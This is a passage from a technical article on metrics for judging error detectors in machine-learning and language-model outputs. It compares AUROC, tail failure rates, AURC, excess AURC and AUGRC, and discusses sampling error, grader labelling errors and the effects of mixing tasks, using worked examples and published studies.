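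These differences are too small to settle the matter. The AUROCs come from 150 test questions, and each has a standard error of about 0.036, larger than the 0.020 gap between them. In six of the twelve combinations of model and question set, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved either AUROC or target calibration error but made the other worse. AUROC and the excess area conflicted in only two. One would expect this if AUROC and the excess area both average over the whole ranking while target calibration error tests a few strict thresholds, although some of the conflicts are probably noise.

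An area over all coverages can also hide poor performance at the coverage a system uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can have a favourable area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, even if it is worse than its rival at 80%.

Phillips and colleagues are right that a good AUROC does not show that a system can meet a strict error target. Their evidence that the combined score fixes this is less consistent. It improved target calibration error over semantic entropy in only five of the twelve cases. For Qwen on trivia, their main illustration of confident errors, the combined score raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but worsened target calibration error from 0.045 to 0.077.

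Target calibration error is also a limited measure of usefulness, because it counts an error rate below the target as a miss and doesn't measure how many questions the system answers. A system that answered only five questions in a hundred could score well, so a developer also needs to know the coverage at each target.

### Choosing a figure for the use

The right figure depends on which outputs people will check or release.

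| Use | Figure to compare | Better choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Check the least confident 20% | Bottom-20% risk, or error recall at a 20% budget | B |
| Release the most confident 20% unchecked | Top-20% risk | A |
| Review a share that could be anywhere from 0% to 100% | AUROC | Neither |
| Accept only outputs with at least a 90% chance of being correct | Failure rates in narrow groups, checked on new outputs | A |

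If a team's budget varies between 5% and 20%, the team can average error recall over that range. AUROC is most useful when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector, for example when researchers publish a general-purpose method.

A developer who uses one detector for both review and release has to weigh its failure rate in the most confident 20% of outputs against its failure rate in the least confident 20%. The developer could instead use one detector to choose which outputs to release and another to choose which to check, with a rule for outputs that both select.

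Reporting all three figures would distinguish A, B and C, but it would not describe the whole ranking. A detector with 1, 5, 1, 10 and 13 failures in the five groups has the same AUROC and tail rates as A, but it has 6 failures among its 40 most confident outputs, while A has 4. Evaluators who have the space should publish the failure count for every group so that readers can work out failure rates at other cutoffs.

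None of these figures is enough if a low score triggers an automatic second attempt instead of a review. In that case, a developer should rank outputs by how likely a second attempt is to fix them, and measure the resulting gain in accuracy. Gulati and Wunder tested second attempts by replacing 10% of the GSM8K answers with the majority answer from five new attempts. For Llama, choosing the problems with the probe raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points more than choosing them at random, and by 1.2 points more than choosing them with the judge. For Gemma, the probe and the judge gave the same accuracy, even though the probe had found far more of Gemma's errors at a 5% review budget. Better error detection could add little accuracy there, because new attempts on all 1,319 problems would have corrected only 19 of Gemma's answers and made 7 correct ones wrong.

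## Comparing detectors on models with different error rates

Detectors A, B and C score the same 100 outputs, so any difference between their results comes from how they rank those outputs. Many published comparisons instead involve different models, which make different numbers of mistakes.

Suppose one hospital's model misreads 10% of scans, and its detector ranks the readings at random, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second hospital's model misreads 30% of the same scans and uses detector A, whose AUROC is 0.776. If each hospital releases the 80% of readings with the highest scores, 10% of the first hospital's released readings are wrong, compared with 21.25% of the second's. The second hospital's system is worse despite its much better detector, and even a perfect detector would only lower its error rate on released readings to 12.5%.

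The comparison depends on what share of its readings each hospital releases. At 40% coverage, 10% of the released readings are wrong at both hospitals. At 20% coverage, the second hospital does better, with 5% wrong compared with 10% at the first.

### Judging a detector and judging a system

AUROC suits a developer who already has a model and needs the detector that ranks that model's outputs best. It can mislead a hospital that is buying a complete product, because the hospital needs to know how many errors will go undetected and may not care whether a low number comes from the model or the detector.

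Some detectors change the model, so they can't be judged separately from it. Jaeger and colleagues point out that adding dropout (switching off random units) or using a different training objective changes which outputs are wrong, so each method is in effect tested on a different set of errors. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may get a higher AUROC by adding failures that are easy to detect.

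Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10 that classified 95.3% of 10,000 test images correctly. They then made a worse version by counting the 300 least confident correct predictions as wrong and changing nothing else. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, and the altered network did not do better than the original at any threshold. But its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because the new failures were all near the bottom of the confidence ranking, where a detector should put them.

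If the 7 correct outputs in detector A's least confident 20% become failures, AUROC rises from 0.776 to 0.869 and that group's failure rate rises from 65% to 100%, while the failure rate of the most confident 20% remains 5%. The detector scores the same or better on all three measures, even though the model makes 7 more mistakes.

Ding and colleagues conclude that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the detectors share the same underlying model. Reporting accuracy beside AUROC would expose the problem, but as Jaeger and colleagues note, someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two. Both papers recommend a single metric that depends on both the model and the detector.

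### AURC

That figure is AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Geifman and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a measure of confidence scores. To compute it, an evaluator accepts the most confident output, then the two most confident, and so on to all n, and averages the failure rates of these sets:

AURC = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (failures among the k most confident outputs ÷ k), for k from 1 to n

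Detector A's thresholds can produce only five coverages, where its selective risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.2125 and 0.30, with an average of 0.1625. Detector B's selective risks are 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1625 and 0.30, with an average of 0.1825. Lower is better, so A does better on this measure, although the two have the same AUROC.

This five-point average skips the coverages inside each tied group. Herzog and colleagues fill them in by averaging over all possible orders of the tied outputs, which gives areas of 0.141 for A and 0.169 for B. The random detector on the 10% model has a selective risk of 0.10 at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.100, better than that of A or B. AURC also ranks the two networks from the CIFAR-10 experiment correctly, at 0.0044 for the original and 0.0061 for the version with 300 extra errors.

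Ding and colleagues also prove that, for two equally accurate models, one model's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere if and only if its risk–coverage curve is at least as low everywhere. When one model's curves are better in this way, AURC and AUROC can't rank the two models in opposite orders. The curves of A and B cross, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

AURC can use graded errors as well as yes-or-no failure labels. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, a 2026 study of brain-tumour models, counts a wrong classification as 1 but scores the error in a tumour outline as 1 minus its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that, with yes-or-no labels, two systems with failures at the same positions in the ranking have the same AURC, however serious those failures are. The proof extends to any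 metric computed only from the positions of the failures, including AUROC and both tail rates.

### Why excess AURC still depends on the model

A model with many failures has a high AURC even with a perfect detector. To compare detectors across problems, Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest AURC that the model allows and call the difference excess AURC. A perfect ranking has no failures among the accepted outputs until coverage passes 1 − r, where r is the base failure rate, and from there its selective risk climbs to r. The area under that curve is approximately

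lowest AURC = r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

This is 0.005 for a model with 10% failures and 0.050 for one with 30%.

| | Random detector, 10% failures | Detector A, 30% failures | Detector B, 30% failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 10% | 21.25% | 16.25% |
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Excess AURC | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

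The table gives reason to doubt that excess AURC can be applied across models, although *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise presents it that way. A random ordering scores 0.095 on the 10% model, about the same as detector A on the 30% model, and B looks worse than random. On the 30% model, a random ordering would score 0.250. Excess AURC subtracts the errors that no detector could have avoided, but a bad ranking still raises the score more when there are more failures to misplace.

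Excess AURC also fails in the CIFAR-10 experiment. When the lowest possible AURC is calculated from each network's accuracy, adding the 300 errors reduces excess AURC from about 0.0033 to 0.0030, so the worse network looks slightly better. Ding and colleagues had already raised this objection in general terms. Herzog and colleagues use excess AURC as their main measure, but they accept that it depends on the error rate and interpret it alongside each malware classifier's F1.

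The difficulty doesn't arise when all the detectors score the same outputs, because the evaluator subtracts the same number from every detector's AURC. One of the malware classifiers, HCC, has two confidence scores for the same predictions. Their excess AURCs were 0.054 and 0.071, and the difference can only come from how the scores rank those predictions.

Dividing a detector's excess by the excess for a random ordering gives 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for an uninformative one. Detector A scores 0.36. On the malware data, Herzog and colleagues found that this normalised version ranked the sixteen scores much as AUROC did, so it added little. The rank correlation was −0.90, negative because lower normalised values are better but higher AUROC is better.

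### AUGRC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) also uses the area under a curve, but plots a different quantity. Its "generalized risk" is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all outputs, not just the accepted ones, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, and lower is again better.

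Out of 100 outputs, detector A accepts 1, 4, 9, 17 and 30 failures at its five coverages. Joining these points with straight lines from zero gives an area of 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.17 + 0.15) = 0.092, where the last term is half of 0.30. The random detector's curve on the 10% model is a straight line from 0 to 0.10, with an area of 0.050. If every coverage were equally likely, an average of 9.2% of all the second hospital's readings would be released errors, compared with 5.0% at the first.

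There is also a formula that needs only accuracy and AUROC. With acc for the share of outputs that are correct,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² ÷ 2

The formula for AUGRC follows from the identity for average error recall, p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC, where p = 1 − acc is the base failure rate. The failures a system accepts are the ones reviewers don't find, so AUGRC equals p multiplied by 1 minus average recall. Detector A's average recall is 0.693, so its AUGRC is 0.3 × 0.307, or 0.092. Substituting the identity for average recall in this product gives the formula.

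For the random detector the two terms are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and 0.1² ÷ 2 = 0.005. For detector A they are 0.224 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.047 and 0.3² ÷ 2 = 0.045. Both sums match the areas. A perfect detector would remove only the first term, so the second hospital's AUGRC can't fall below 0.045, which is only slightly below the 0.05 the first hospital gets with a random detector.

The first term also depends on the model's error rate, because it includes the factor acc × (1 − acc), which is larger for the model with more failures. This is why the term is slightly higher for detector A (0.047) than for random ordering (0.045). Dividing the term by that factor gives 1 − AUROC.

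Traub and colleagues interpret AUGRC as the chance that, of two randomly drawn outputs, both are failures, or one is a failure and has the higher score. That chance is actually twice the AUGRC, and for detector A it is 0.184. If one randomly drawn output's score is used as the threshold, AUGRC is the chance that a second randomly drawn output is a failure and the system accepts it.

When labels are yes or no, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it is 0.092 for both A and B. It adds no information about the ranking if the reader already has accuracy and AUROC, but it does set a fixed trade-off between them, which Jaeger and colleagues wanted from a single score.

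Papers report these areas on different scales. Traub and colleagues multiply them by 1,000, and Herzog and colleagues multiply excess AURC by 100. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUGRC unscaled.

### How much a confident failure should count

AURC and AUGRC weight a failure near the top of the ranking very differently. A failure at position j is in the accepted set at every coverage from j ÷ n upwards. At each of these coverages, it adds the same amount under AUGRC, but under AURC it adds 1 ÷ k, where k is the number of outputs accepted, which is large when k is small.

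| Position of the failure among 100 outputs | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0419 | 0.0099 |
| 20 | 0.0164 | 0.0081 |
| 50 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 80 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 |
| 100 (least confident) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Moving a failure from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.010, while moving one from 50th place to last lowers it by only 0.007. The imbalance grows in larger datasets. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with lower scores. The weight is 0.7 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, with no upper limit.

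Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive. They argue that selective risk suits one chosen threshold because it describes outputs already accepted. Averaging it over all thresholds, they say, doesn't give the risk for an output that has yet to be accepted or rejected. They also require that a metric improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, and AURC breaks this rule. Suppose detector A's middle group had 6 failures instead of 5. The model would then have 31 failures and the detector's AUROC would be 0.771, both worse than for detector B. Yet its AURC would be 0.148, still well below B's 0.169.

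In a real case on CIFAR-10, one system used a network trained with an extra option to abstain, and the other used the entropy of repeated predictions. The first was more accurate and had the higher AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. The first system's selective risk had four sharp peaks at coverages up to about 27%, each caused by one of its 446 failures. Both systems' most confident failures were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may penalise a detector heavily for mistakes in the dataset.

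When 13 confidence scores were ranked on six image datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, the top three differed between the metrics on five of the datasets. Part of the difference comes from tuning, because some training settings were chosen separately for each metric. On the BREEDS images, one entropy score ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC, but with identical settings it ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, the abstention score rose from eighth under AURC to third under AUGRC even with identical settings, so the metric alone can make a large difference.

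Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC because it gives more weight to confident errors at low coverages, the region they most want to examine. A malware classifier's confident mistakes stay accepted as the threshold tightens, so no analyst sees them. The two measures ordered their sixteen scores similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. DRMD, whose most confident predictions were often wrong, and DeepDrebin, which had the lowest excess AURC, differed by 0.0087 in excess AURC and 0.0026 in AUGRC. The AUGRC gap is smaller partly because of scale, since a random ordering has an AURC equal to the error rate r and an AUGRC of half that.

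The main argument for AUGRC, that a metric must improve with AUROC, depends on AUROC measuring ranking quality correctly, which is the point in dispute. A hospital that releases only its most confident readings has good reason to prefer A to B despite their equal AUROCs. The main argument for AURC is that it gives confident failures extra weight, but AUGRC also counts these failures at every coverage where they are accepted. AURC's extra weight comes from dividing by a small number of accepted outputs, so it is justified only if users will actually accept so few.

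The evidence about mislabelled images is a stronger reason to be cautious with AURC, although it comes from two systems on one dataset. AURC suits systems that may answer only a small share of cases, while AUGRC is a better fit when a system will answer most of them. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for teams that know their likely range of coverage.

### Which comparisons AUROC and the tail rates allow

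| | Two detectors on the same outputs | Two models, each with its own detector, on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Shows which ranking is better on average | Doesn't show which system releases fewer errors |
| Top-20% risk | Shows which detector is better for releasing 20% | Shows which system is better for releasing 20% |
| Bottom-20% risk | Shows which detector finds more failures in a 20% review | Can be high because the detector is good or because the model is poor |

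Of the three measures, only the top-20% risk lets a hospital answer its question directly, and only if the hospital releases a fifth of its readings. This risk is 10% at the first hospital and 5% at the second, the opposite order from their selective risks at 80% coverage. The bottom-20% risk is easier to misread. It is 10% at the first hospital and 65% at the second, partly because the second model makes many more errors. The lifts, 1 and 2.2, correctly rank detector A higher, although their maximum possible values also differ.

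A higher AUROC on a different model isn't firm evidence of a better detection method, either. The weaker model may simply make more obvious mistakes, as the altered CIFAR-10 network did. When a detector can work with any model, researchers can check this by running both detectors on both models and comparing AUROCs within each model. When a method changes the model's training, researchers can't separate the detector from the model as cleanly, so they should report accuracy and AUROC for each system, along with selective risk at the coverages users are likely to choose. Jaeger and colleagues also recommend keeping the architecture and training procedure as similar as possible across methods, so that any change in accuracy is due to the method.

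## Sampling error and labelling error

Detector A's AUROC of 0.776 comes from 100 outputs, and another 100 outputs from the same model would give a somewhat different value. The failure labels may also be wrong, and collecting more outputs doesn't remove that error.

### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of AUROC, which is its typical variation from one sample to the next. With A for the AUROC, f for the number of failures and c for the number of correct outputs,

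SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (f − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (f × c)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random failures both score below one random correct output, and Q₂ is the chance that one random failure scores below both of two random correct outputs. The formula includes them because the pairs aren't independent. Detector A's 2,100 pairs come from only 100 outputs, so a single failure with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order.

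Under a convenient assumption about how the scores are distributed, Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). For detector A these are 0.634 and 0.678, and with 30 failures and 70 correct outputs the standard error is 0.055. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.67 to 0.88. (Swapping f and c by mistake would give 0.047.)

Hanley and McNeil also show how to estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting from the data. This gives a standard error of 0.050 for detector A and 0.058 for detector B, even though their AUROCs are equal. The shortcut is good enough for planning a study, but counting is better after the data are collected. When AUROC is close to 1, a symmetric confidence interval fits poorly, so Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric one.

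The size of the rarer class limits the precision of the AUROC estimate. Adding 630 correct outputs to detector A's 70, with the same 30 failures, would lower the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.051. It would stay above 0.050 however many correct outputs were added, because every pair would still include one of those 30 failures. Labelling 100 more outputs with the usual mix would give 60 failures and 140 correct outputs in total, and would lower the standard error to 0.039. An evaluator planning a study should therefore check how many outputs of the rarer class it will contain.

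### Comparing detectors on the same outputs

Two detectors that score the same outputs tend to do well or badly together, because some samples are easier than others. The standard error of the difference between their AUROCs is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples. With both standard errors at 0.055, the result is 0.078 if ρ is zero and 0.049 if ρ is 0.6. Ignoring the correlation can therefore hide a real difference.

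A follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), takes ρ from a table that assumes normally distributed scores. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) avoids that assumption. For each output, the method computes the share of opposite-class outputs that the detector ranks it correctly against. The spread of these shares gives each detector's standard error, and how the two detectors' shares vary together gives ρ.

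DeLong's test suits a comparison of AUROCs on independent outputs. A paired bootstrap is more flexible for error recall, tail rates or related outputs. The evaluator draws outputs at random with replacement to make a new sample of the original size, computes the chosen measure for both detectors, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

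Two detectors can differ in performance even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Gulati and Wunder used 2,000 repetitions to compare their probe with the judge. For error recall at a 5% budget on Qwen's school mathematics answers, the separate 95% intervals are about 31% to 50% for the probe and 23% to 40% for the judge. The paired interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 percentage points, which excludes zero.

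The 95% intervals account only for variation in the test answers. They leave out variation among the probe's five networks, which started from different random values and whose AUROCs had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014. The intervals also don't correct for making six comparisons. If six independent comparisons involved no real differences, at least one 95% interval would exclude zero about 26% of the time.

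### Intervals for the tail rates

An evaluator can put an exact 95% binomial interval around a tail rate. The upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. The lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number or more.

| Group | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector A, most confident 20% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
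| Detector B, most confident 20% | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| Detector A, least confident 20% | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
| Detector B, least confident 20% | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |

A hundred outputs are too few to tell whether A or B has the lower failure rate among its most confident 20%. A paired comparison wouldn't help much. Even if A's one failure were also among B's three, the comparison would depend on the other two, and if the detectors were equally good, both of those failures would count against the same detector half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 15%, an evaluator would need about 140 outputs in each top group, or 700 labelled outputs in all, if the groups were independent.

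A count of zero failures is also consistent with a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n. The limit is 14% for zero failures in 20 outputs and 1.5% for zero in 200. A top-20% group of 200 requires 1,000 labelled outputs.

The group's score cutoff depends on the sample, but the binomial interval treats it as fixed in advance. A bootstrap can account for this only if the evaluator sorts each resample again and takes its own top 20%. For example, one resample of detector A's outputs might contain only 16 draws from the most confident group. The other four places in the top 20% then go to the next group, where 15% are failures, so the expected top-20% risk is 7% instead of 5%.

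Gulati and Wunder re-rank every resample in this way. They also resample failures and correct outputs separately, which keeps the base failure rate fixed. This works for comparing recalls, but for a single tail rate it omits variation in the number of failures a new sample would contain.

A bootstrap is less reliable when failures are few. More than a third of resamples would omit the one failure in detector A's top group, and no resample can contain a kind of failure that the original sample lacked. The binomial interval is safer for a single tail rate based on only a few failures.

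### Related outputs

Both methods assume that outputs are independent. Suppose the 100 outputs are readings of ten scans from each of ten patients, and the correlation between failures on the same patient is 0.5. Those readings estimate a failure rate only about as precisely as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 18, independent readings would. The evaluator should resample patients in the bootstrap, keeping each patient's ten readings together. The same applies to several answers to one question, or several turns in one conversation.

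*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap repetitions draws 82 whole papers with replacement and pools the pairs of points from those papers. A language model judged whether each pair was similar, so each repetition also varies the model's estimated error rates. The resulting interval includes uncertainty from both the choice of papers and the model's errors.

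### An audit with five correct answers

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter language models. Each model answered 200 trivia questions. Llama got 12 right and Qwen got 5, so correct outputs were the rare class.

| Detector | AUROC on Llama (95% interval) | AUROC on Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
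| Word overlap among samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| Contradictions among samples | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

The intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. Qwen has only five correct answers, so each accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.2. The four detectors differ by only 0.036. The intervals are also rough, because a bootstrap that resamples correct and incorrect answers separately can draw only 126 different combinations of the five correct answers.

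Mittal and Mittal conclude that word overlap is statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy and contradiction checking, the two methods that need more compute. They infer this from the overlap between separate intervals, without a paired test. They had decided in advance to count the prediction as confirmed if the AUROC for word overlap fell inside the interval of at least one of those two methods on at least half of the models. A smaller study would have had wider intervals and so been more likely to confirm the prediction. The data are consistent with either a tie or a large difference.

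Their other main finding is that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 4 of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a result this negative would arise by chance one time in six. They acknowledge the small number of correct answers and call the result a counterexample to the assumption that rankings transfer. Even that seems too strong, because sampling error could account for the changes in order. Their advice to test a detector on the model that will use it is still sensible.

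### Wrong labels and failure rates

If a grader marks 5% of correct outputs as failures, a detector whose most confident 20% contains no failures will still have a measured top-20% risk of about 5%. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the labelling error.

For the general case, let r be the true failure rate in a group, a the share of correct outputs that the grader marks as failures, and m the share of failures that it misses. If these shares don't depend on the confidence score,

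measured rate = r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × a

Solving for r gives

r = (measured rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − m)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With a at 5% and m at 10%, detector A's top-20% risk would on average be measured as 9.25% instead of 5%, and its bottom-20% risk as 60.25% instead of 65%. The measured base failure rate would be 30.5% instead of 30%, so grading errors can nearly double the measured risk in the top 20% while barely changing the overall failure rate.

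The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − a − m. If a and m are both 40%, it makes an interval five times as wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable with such weak graders. It also describes a method that, in its simplest form, takes the failure rate people find in a random sample and adds the grader's rate on all outputs minus its rate on that sample. If people find failures in 6% of the sample, and the grader marks 10% of the sample and 9% of all outputs as failures, the estimate is 6 + 9 − 10 = 5%.

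Missed failures are especially dangerous when the measured rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language-model judges of agents that carry out transactions, and found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a grader caught exactly a fifth of individual failures and never marked a correct output wrong, zero marked failures in 200 outputs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7.4%, compared with 1.5% if it caught every failure. If the share it catches is unknown, a zero puts no upper limit on the true rate. The paper therefore calls for independent human labels before anyone draws a conclusion from a zero.

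### Wrong labels and AUROC

The effect on AUROC follows from drawing one output that the grader marked correct and one that it marked as a failure. Let u be the share of marked-correct outputs that really are correct, and v the share of marked failures that really are failures. If the errors don't depend on the score within each true class, there are four cases:

- both labels are right (chance u × v), and the correct output scores higher with chance A
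- both outputs are really correct (chance u × (1 − v)), and either is equally likely to score higher
- both are really failures (chance (1 − u) × v), and again either is equally likely to score higher
- both labels are wrong (chance (1 − u) × (1 − v)), and the output marked correct scores higher with chance 1 − A

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (u + v − 1) × (A − ½)

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. Its main text calls the measured AUROC unbiased in this case, but its appendix correctly shows that the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5. As long as u + v is above 1, detectors tested on the same outputs keep their true order on average, but the gaps between them shrink and become harder to detect. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022)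 uses the inverse formula to recover AUROC after participants deliberately flip some labels for privacy. It cites *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) for the relation.

Labelling error makes the measured AUROC depend on the base failure rate. If 5% of correct outputs are marked as failures (a) and 10% of failures are marked as correct (m), detector A's measured AUROC is 0.733 instead of 0.776. With ten times as many correct outputs and the same number of failures, the true AUROC would still be 0.776, but the measured one would fall to 0.619 because more than half of the outputs marked as failures would actually be correct.

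This formula also helps interpret another result from Mittal and Mittal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. An automatic grader, which measured word overlap with reference answers, marked about 60% of answers correct, although published accuracy for such models is below 30%. They blame the grader, which they estimate marked about half of the wrong answers correct.

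The grader looks unreliable, but passing wrong answers doesn't by itself explain the result. If 25% of answers were right and the grader passed all of those and half of the rest, u would be 0.4 and v would be 1. Detectors that reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia would then score about 0.58 to 0.66 if they were equally good here. The grader may also have rejected many correct answers, or the detectors may really be worse on TruthfulQA, where a model can repeat a popular falsehood consistently. Human labels for a sample of the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

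### When the grader shares the detector's biases

The formulas do not hold when the grader's mistakes depend on the score. Suppose a grader wrongly marks four of detector A's correct outputs as failures. If all four are in the least confident group, measured AUROC rises to 0.830 and the bottom-20% risk to 85%, which makes the detector look better than it is. If all four are in the most confident group, AUROC falls to 0.687 and the top-20% risk rises to 25%.

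Answer length can produce such errors. One common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some automatic graders measure word overlap with a short reference answer and penalise extra words. A correct answer can then both get a low confidence score and be wrongly labelled a failure because of its length, and the evaluator counts this as a success for the detector.

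Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven graders, on four models and four question sets. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models did the grading. People also labelled 450 of the answers, and the language-model graders matched those labels most closely. This is good evidence that length appeared to work partly because of how the answers were graded.

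The choice of grader can therefore determine which detector appears best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) picked graders to favour particular methods, which changed how often each method ranked in the top three. Evaluators should choose the grader before they see the results.

Language-model graders can also share biases with detectors, especially if the same model does both jobs, as Santilli and colleagues caution. A similar problem arises when one grader labels both the training and test answers for a probe, because the probe can learn to predict the grader's mistakes. For example, Gulati and Wunder's rule for competition mathematics doesn't accept 0.5 as equal to ½. A probe that learned to give low scores to answers in a format the rule rejects would be credited with detecting errors even when the answers were correct.

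An evaluator can have people label random samples from the most and least confident 20%, without showing them the scores, and estimate the grader's errors separately in each group. A correction based on the grader's average error rates doesn't work, because its error rates differ between the two ends of the ranking.

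## Mixed tasks and changed conditions

Evaluation sets often mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a language model gets 10 of 100 easy questions wrong and 50 of 100 hard questions wrong, and a detector gives every easy answer the same high score and every hard answer the same low one. Within each group of 100, all the scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and the detector can't tell wrong answers from right ones.

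Over all 200 answers, the same detector looks useful, although it has only identified the hard questions. The 60 failures and 140 correct answers make 8,400 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 4,500 of them, and 3,400 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) ÷ 8,400, or 0.738. The most confident 20% consists of 40 easy answers, with an expected failure rate of 10%. The least confident 20% consists of 40 hard answers, with an expected failure rate of 50%. The base failure rate is 30%, so these two rates also make the detector look useful.

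### Ranking within groups and between them

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the detector's scores on pairs of answers from the same set and on mixed pairs, which combine an answer from the easy set with one from the hard set. In the example, the detector scores 0.5 on the 3,400 same-set pairs and 0.9 on the 5,000 mixed pairs. The more the sets' failure rates differ, the more a detector can gain from the mixed pairs alone.

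Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose another detector ranks every correct answer above every failure within each set, but scores every answer to a hard question above every answer to an easy one. Its AUROC is 1 on each set, but 3,900 ÷ 8,400, or 0.464, when the sets are pooled.

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) found in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* that which detector looks better can depend on whether the ranking is pooled or within-group. They trained models to outline the prostate or the hippocampus in MRI scans from one source, then tested them on scans from others. The prostate test scans came from five outside sites with different equipment, and the average Dice overlap score ranged from 18% to 89% across sites.

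One of the paper's detectors measures how unusual the outline's shape is, and another measures how unusual the image features inside the outline are. The table gives excess AURC (lower is better) multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within sites | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within sites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outline shape | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Image features | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

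When Joham and colleagues pooled cases across sites, the shape detector was clearly better on the prostate and the image detector on the hippocampus. Within sites, they could not distinguish the two detectors on either organ. The within-site prostate result is imprecise, because each site had only 12 to 30 cases, but it removes the apparent reason to prefer the shape detector. In the hippocampus data, one of the two outside sources supplied 270 of the 320 cases, so a detector could rank the other source's cases badly and its pooled result would barely change.

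Joham and colleagues also point to detectors that use the whole image and ignore the outline. One had an excess AURC of 5.5 when sites were pooled and 7.5 within sites. They attribute the lower pooled value to the credit the detector gets for separating easy sites from hard ones. This is plausible, but the two values aren't strictly comparable because excess AURC depends on the error rate.

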